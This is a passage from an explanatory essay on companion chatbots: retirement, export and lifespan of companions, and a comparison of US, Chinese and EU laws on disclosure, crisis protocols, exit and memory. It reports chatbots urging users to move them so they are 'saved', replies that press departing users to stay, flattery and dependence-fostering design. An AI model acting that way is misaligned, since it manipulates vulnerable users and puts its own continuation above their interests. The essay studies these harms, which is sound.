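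A move also leaves the user dependent on another company, which could later make the same decision. Running the companion at home avoids this but requires money and technical skill. When one RedNote user suggested that someone rebuild a companion locally, that person replied that they didn't own a computer.

Many people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* said their companion had encouraged them to move it, and according to the paper, this probably motivated them. A chatbot whose replies urge people to save it makes the empathic shutdown problem worse. If a company withdraws a character because it is harmful, a convenient transfer tool could help users recreate it on a service with fewer safeguards.

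### Keeping the old model available

Lai suggests optional access to old models, which would preserve the familiar manner that an export often loses. The company would have to pay to keep running the old model and fixing its problems. An old model may also be less safe than its replacement. If the company charges for access, only users who can pay will benefit.

Continued access can also delay a loss without preventing it. After OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, paying users lost it again six months later. Yuan and colleagues found that some users who had moved to a copy of their companion kept the original's account in case the company restored the service. They couldn't accept that the original was gone, even though they could no longer talk to it. A company that offers temporary access should therefore announce a firm end date at the same time.

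A bankrupt company can't keep such a promise unless it has arranged for someone else to pay. Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a closure plan when they launch a product. The plan might include insurance to keep the servers running, or a binding commitment to publish the code or hand the service to another organisation. Publishing everything would protect users best against a business failure, but nobody could withdraw the companion if it turned out to be dangerous.

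Storing a model is much cheaper than running it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise that users could keep talking to them. A retired model could therefore return, and that possibility may comfort some users and keep others waiting.

### Announcing a lifespan at the start

A company could instead tell users from the beginning how long the relationship will last. Psychotherapy offers a precedent. In the 1970s the psychiatrist James Mann developed a 12-session treatment in which therapist and patient knew the date of the last session from the start and discussed the patient's feelings about the ending as part of the treatment.

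Knox and colleagues point to a gentler ending in some versions of the Tamagotchi, where a well-kept pet could grow up, find a partner and leave without dying. They suggest that a companion chatbot could likewise become more independent over time or reach the end of a story. This might spare the user some guilt, but it would also present a programmed event as the companion's own wish.

Like a cap on the length of a programme, a fixed lifespan can run out too soon, and users can get round it by starting again. Knowing that time is short might even make each conversation feel more precious.

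The deeper objection is that many adults may not want an ending. People keep diaries for decades, and nobody asks them to plan a last entry. If the man wrote to a chatbot about Ruth once a week for the next ten years, and slept well and saw his friends, it is hard to say what an ending would achieve.

Knox and colleagues point out that people can want something and also want to stop wanting it, as many smokers do. This is a good reason to ask users how long they want a companion, and to ask again when that time is up, but a weaker reason to decide for them. Children and people who can no longer stop may need a firmer limit, but most adults should be free to continue.

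Users who want to leave should be able to leave completely. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes someone who deleted a chat's history, turned off its automatic messages and archived it, but still received notifications from it most days. Whatever a company decides about farewells and old models, it can make sure its companion stops contacting people who have left.

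The man can't stop using the chatbot completely, because he still needs its help with letters to the pension office. He could save what he wrote about Ruth, delete the chatbot's memories of her and start a new conversation for the letters. If he wants one last conversation about her, the chatbot should help him have it and not suggest another. He may prefer to write about her less and less often until he no longer thinks of doing it.

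## What do laws require of companion chatbots?

None of the laws below requires a company to help the man if he wants to write about Ruth less often. The laws mostly protect children and people in immediate danger, and most of the duties apply only during a conversation. The first of these laws took effect in November 2025, so courts have had little time to interpret them.

| Law or proposal | Whom it mainly protects | Status in early December 2026 |
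|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Users of any age | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Users of any age, with extra duties towards known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like interactive AI | Users of any age, with extra duties towards minors and older people | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's S9051B | Under-18s | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
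| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Under-18s | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| European Union's KIDS Act | Minors | A European Commission proposal of 17 September 2026, with no start date |

Hawaii also has a law in force, and laws in nine more states start in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

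### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

All twelve states require some disclosure, but they differ on when a company must give it. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". An adult who has designed their own Replika partner is hardly misled, so the company may not have to notify them. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI.

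New York's companion law has no such test. Companies must give the notice at the start of a session and at least once every three hours of continuous use, as AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains. Washington will also require companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to minors.

WSKG (2025) reported that New York assemblymember Alex Bores defended the repeated notices, saying that a reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment". No published trial has tested whether reminders have this effect on users of companion chatbots, most of whom already know they are talking to a chatbot.

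China requires companies to show every user a notice, and to show an extra pop-up when they detect signs of excessive dependence or addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The pop-up is at least aimed at people who may have a problem, but the rules don't define the signs.

### Break reminders and time limits

SB 243 requires companion chatbots to show users known to be minors a notice at least every three hours that "reminds the user to take a break". New York requires a notice every three hours for users of all ages, but it only has to mention that the chatbot is an AI.

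China sets the reminder interval at two hours for users of any age. The government's December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The draft reminder would have asked users to pause. The final version keeps the two-hour interval but asks users only to pay attention to how long they have been using the service.

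California will soon require more than reminders. Under SB 1119 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), a company that admits children must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, so they are fixed for a teenager without a linked parent account.

For six months before these limits begin, California will apparently not require break reminders for children, although companies can keep the ones they have. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, as the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) confirms. Legislators set no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws do. The replacement duties start on 1 July.

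### Crisis protocols

All twelve states require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Most make this a condition of offering the chatbot. California also requires companies to publish details of their protocol for doing this.

A company can usually satisfy these laws by giving the user a helpline number, without connecting them to anyone there. Oregon also requires the company to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia require an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

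SB 1119 comes closer to a warm handover. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless this risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. Since the company may choose, a button in the app could be enough.

Chinese companies must collect details such as a guardian or emergency contact at registration, and contact that person promptly if the user's life appears to be in danger. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. The final text only requires companies to intervene with help and other necessary measures. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives the final text in full in Japanese translation.

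From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. They don't have to report how many users called the number they were given. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that the software has become better at detecting those who are.

### Letting people leave

If a 15-year-old types "I think I'll log off now" and the chatbot replies "You're leaving already?", the chatbot is using the most common tactic in the audit of farewells.

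China has the clearest rule against chatbots keeping users from leaving. The final measures keep the draft's requirement for an easy exit and its ban on preventing users from leaving. They specify that continuing the interaction is one way of breaking that ban. They mention requests to leave made through on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords. An ordinary "good night" might not count as a keyword, so a company could argue that the user never asked to leave.

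In California, SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently". This requirement would probably cover the reply to the 15-year-old.

S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), is less clear on goodbyes because it doesn't mention them. It bans "emotional appeals" and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. Those rules would prohibit "I exist solely for you, remember?" but might still allow "You're leaving already?"

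Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law forbids chatbot replies that press adults to stay when they say goodbye. The man has more protection from such replies in Beijing than he would in New York or Los Angeles.

### Memory and simulated feelings

S9051B lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Few people would defend some of them, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep the chats secret, but others are ordinary companion behavior. Chatbots may not suggest to minors that they are human or alive, or that they have human emotions. They also may not flatter, offer personal opinions or ask unsolicited questions about feelings. New York's 2025 law used such questions to help define a companion.

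The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped that rule but tightened the one on flattery, which had originally banned it only where it took priority over the user's safety.

The hardest clause bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The bill doesn't define a session. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child.

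The same problem arises if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next. The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations, except for safety reasons (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). SB 1119 turns persistent memory off by default but exempts information needed to keep the child safe, while S9051B has no such exception.

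Legislators who limit chatbots' memory may be giving up a lot for a small benefit, since memory barely affected attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. But the participants were adults who had short daily chats, and a lonely 12-year-old might respond differently. Limiting memory also protects a child's privacy, whether or not it reduces attachment.

China bans companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and requires a guardian's consent before they offer other human-like services to children under 14. Connecticut's law could have a similar effect. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

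### After the session or the service ends

Very few legal duties concern what happens after the chat closes, and most of them are in China. There, a company that stops providing its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, announce the closure promptly. It must also let users copy and delete their chat records.

The notice can be short, because the measures set no minimum period. The draft measures also dealt with outages and the removal of individual functions, but the final article refers only to stopping the service. A change like Replika's in 2023, which removed one feature and kept the app running, may therefore require no notice.

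California's and New York's companion laws don't require companies to warn users before a companion closes or changes, so a company could retire a character overnight without breaking them. Tobey and colleagues mention no such requirement in their comparison of the twelve states. A few provisions of SB 1119 do apply outside the conversation. Push notifications to children must be off by default, which would stop "I miss you" messages from arriving during school. If a conversation shows a risk of serious self-harm and the company has alerted a parent, it must keep the record for at least three years.

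No rule requires a companion chatbot to end a conversation with a closing step, as a trauma therapist would end a session. If a teenager is describing a death when California's one-hour limit is reached, the company will have met its duty by ending the conversation.

### Who enforces the rules

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty or minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Anyone it injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
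| SB 1119 | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Penalty of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| S9051B | New York's attorney general | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation |
| China's measures | Several government departments | Fine of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 |

In New York, unlawful replies could in theory cost a company $25,000 each, or $25 million for a thousand. China's largest fine is close to $25,000 in total, but Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would matter far more to the company than the fine.

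S9051B applies if a chatbot shows an unsafe feature "at any point" in an interaction, so one bad reply may be enough. SB 1119 generally requires reasonable measures, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully could defend itself after an isolated mistake. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also pay for independent audits, the first by 2029. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032, and they probably include most makers of purpose-built companions.

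So far, officials have mostly relied on older laws. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 for breaching data protection law. That January, advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for encouraging emotional dependence. Kentucky's attorney general has reportedly brought the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company (JD Supra, *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

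### How could a regulator measure dependence?

New York's list describes chatbot replies, which an official can read. China and the European Commission have the more ambitious aim of preventing emotional dependence, but neither of their texts gives a test for it. Chinese companies may not cater excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The Commission's KIDS Act would have companies avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

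A regulator could start by testing how a chatbot behaves. For example, it could send an app 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that press the user to stay. This test is cheap, and an inspector can repeat it after every update. But an app could pass and still attract people who can't stop using it. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and encourages them to come back. Each message looks harmless by itself, but dependence may develop over months.

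China requires safety assessments that include the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. Those figures would show which products people use for hours every night, but not whether the users are dependent or simply have insomnia.

A randomised trial could separate a design's effects from problems its users already had. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot led about one more person in 23 to want it more while liking it less. A European regulator would have to decide whether an effect on one person in 23 makes warmth "likely" to create dependence, and whether that pattern of ratings counts as dependence. The participants were adults, and testing a possibly harmful design on children for months would be hard to justify. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

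In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) find similar weaknesses in China's measures. They want clearer definitions and want companies to consider users' mental state when identifying who is vulnerable. This would fit the evidence better than age alone, since a recently bereaved adult may be at more risk than a cheerful 16-year-old. But it would also require companies to infer users' mental health from private messages.

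For now, bans on particular replies are easier to enforce than bans on fostering dependence. A regulator could ban those replies and also require large companies to follow a sample of users over time, to learn whether the banned replies were the ones that fostered dependence.

### Should the rules reach general assistants?

The man uses his assistant to write letters to the pension office by day and to talk about the hospital at night, so a law that applies only to products sold as companions would not cover it.

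Laws and bills differ in which chatbots they cover. New York's 2025 law covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. SB 243 covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could describe ChatGPT. China excludes work assistants and educational services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The KIDS Act would apply the same duties to companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots.

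S9051B has the widest definition, covering any generative AI system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't discuss anything else. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that a similar definition in an earlier version would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring software that adapts to a pupil, and asked for an age limit of 13 instead of 18.

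This breadth affects adults too. A company may provide the listed features only after confirming by an approved method that the user isn't a minor, and an adult's word isn't enough. If the man lived in New York and declined the age check, his assistant could not use what he had written about Ruth the night before.

The rules should cover a general assistant when it acts as a companion, because users drift from one use to the other without changing apps. But the duties could depend on the conversation. A spelling tutor would work just as well if it were banned from making pupils feel guilty about leaving, but it could become a worse tutor if it were also banned from remembering what they find difficult.

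### The critics and the supporters

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the broadest case against the new laws. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, including age checks for everyone, warning labels and time limits, and repeating vague claims about addiction. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could also subject companies to conflicting rules. Ambrose would prefer a device setting that lets parents mark a user as a child, better parental controls, and specific duties for conversations about suicide.

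Ambrose favours time limits that parents set, and California lets parents change its limits, so their disagreement on time limits is over what should happen to children whose parents do nothing. Ambrose also warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did.

A more serious objection is that S9051B is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the bill leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. A cautious company might therefore make its chatbot cold with every teenager, including one who has just disclosed abuse. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also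 argues that the vagueness raises free speech concerns.

Supporters reply that children have already died and that companies have had time to act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Bores cited the case of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reports that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. Their support counts for something, but it can't show that these particular rules will work, and clinicians elsewhere worry about abrupt refusals. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which could settle some of the unclear cases.

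### When a rule takes the companion away

Critics also fear that strict rules will cut isolated people off from companion chatbots. CCIA predicts that minors will move to foreign or underground ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill, in 2025 over a related concern. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, he wanted to protect children without a rule that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

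China's measures forbid virtual partners only for minors, and they encourage companionship services for older people. Yet *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao all suspended their customised characters. Adults lost access too, including Li, the 24-year-old postgraduate who had a Doubao character. A company that offers such characters must identify minors, watch for dependence and submit safety assessments, and may find it cheaper to close the feature.

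S9051B removes features but lets children keep using chatbots, so supporters can fairly say it isn't a ban. A teenager whose companion stops remembering her and no longer claims to care may still feel she has lost it. Neither S9051B nor SB 1119 requires companies to prepare children for that change or to check how they are doing afterwards.
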